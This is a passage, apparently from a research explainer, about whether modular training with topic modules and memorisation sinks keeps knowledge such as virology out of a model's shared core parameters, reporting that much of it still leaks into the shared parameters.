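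But the researchers had to impose the separation. In the children's stories run where every topic batch updated the core, training stored much of each topic in the shared parameters, even though each topic had its own module that was always on for its stories. Without its modules, the model still reached 0.89 on those topics, about halfway between the filtered models and a model trained on everything, and a little fine-tuning brought it to 0.97. An ordinary network has no such modules, which is one reason to expect sharing there, and the theorem on repeated stories gives another.

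The memorisation sinks seem to show the opposite. Their shared neurons also learned from every text, yet most of the memory of particular stories ended up elsewhere. The results probably differ because the models had to learn different things. Training on other stories erodes a model's memory of one story's exact wording, but it reinforces much of what the model needs to write a good story about aliens. If the same holds for virology, details such as the year 1974 would collect in protected neurons almost by themselves, while working knowledge of how viruses behave would stay in the core unless a mask kept it out. An ordinary network has no neurons protected by design, but some may be protected by accident if they respond to little besides virology.
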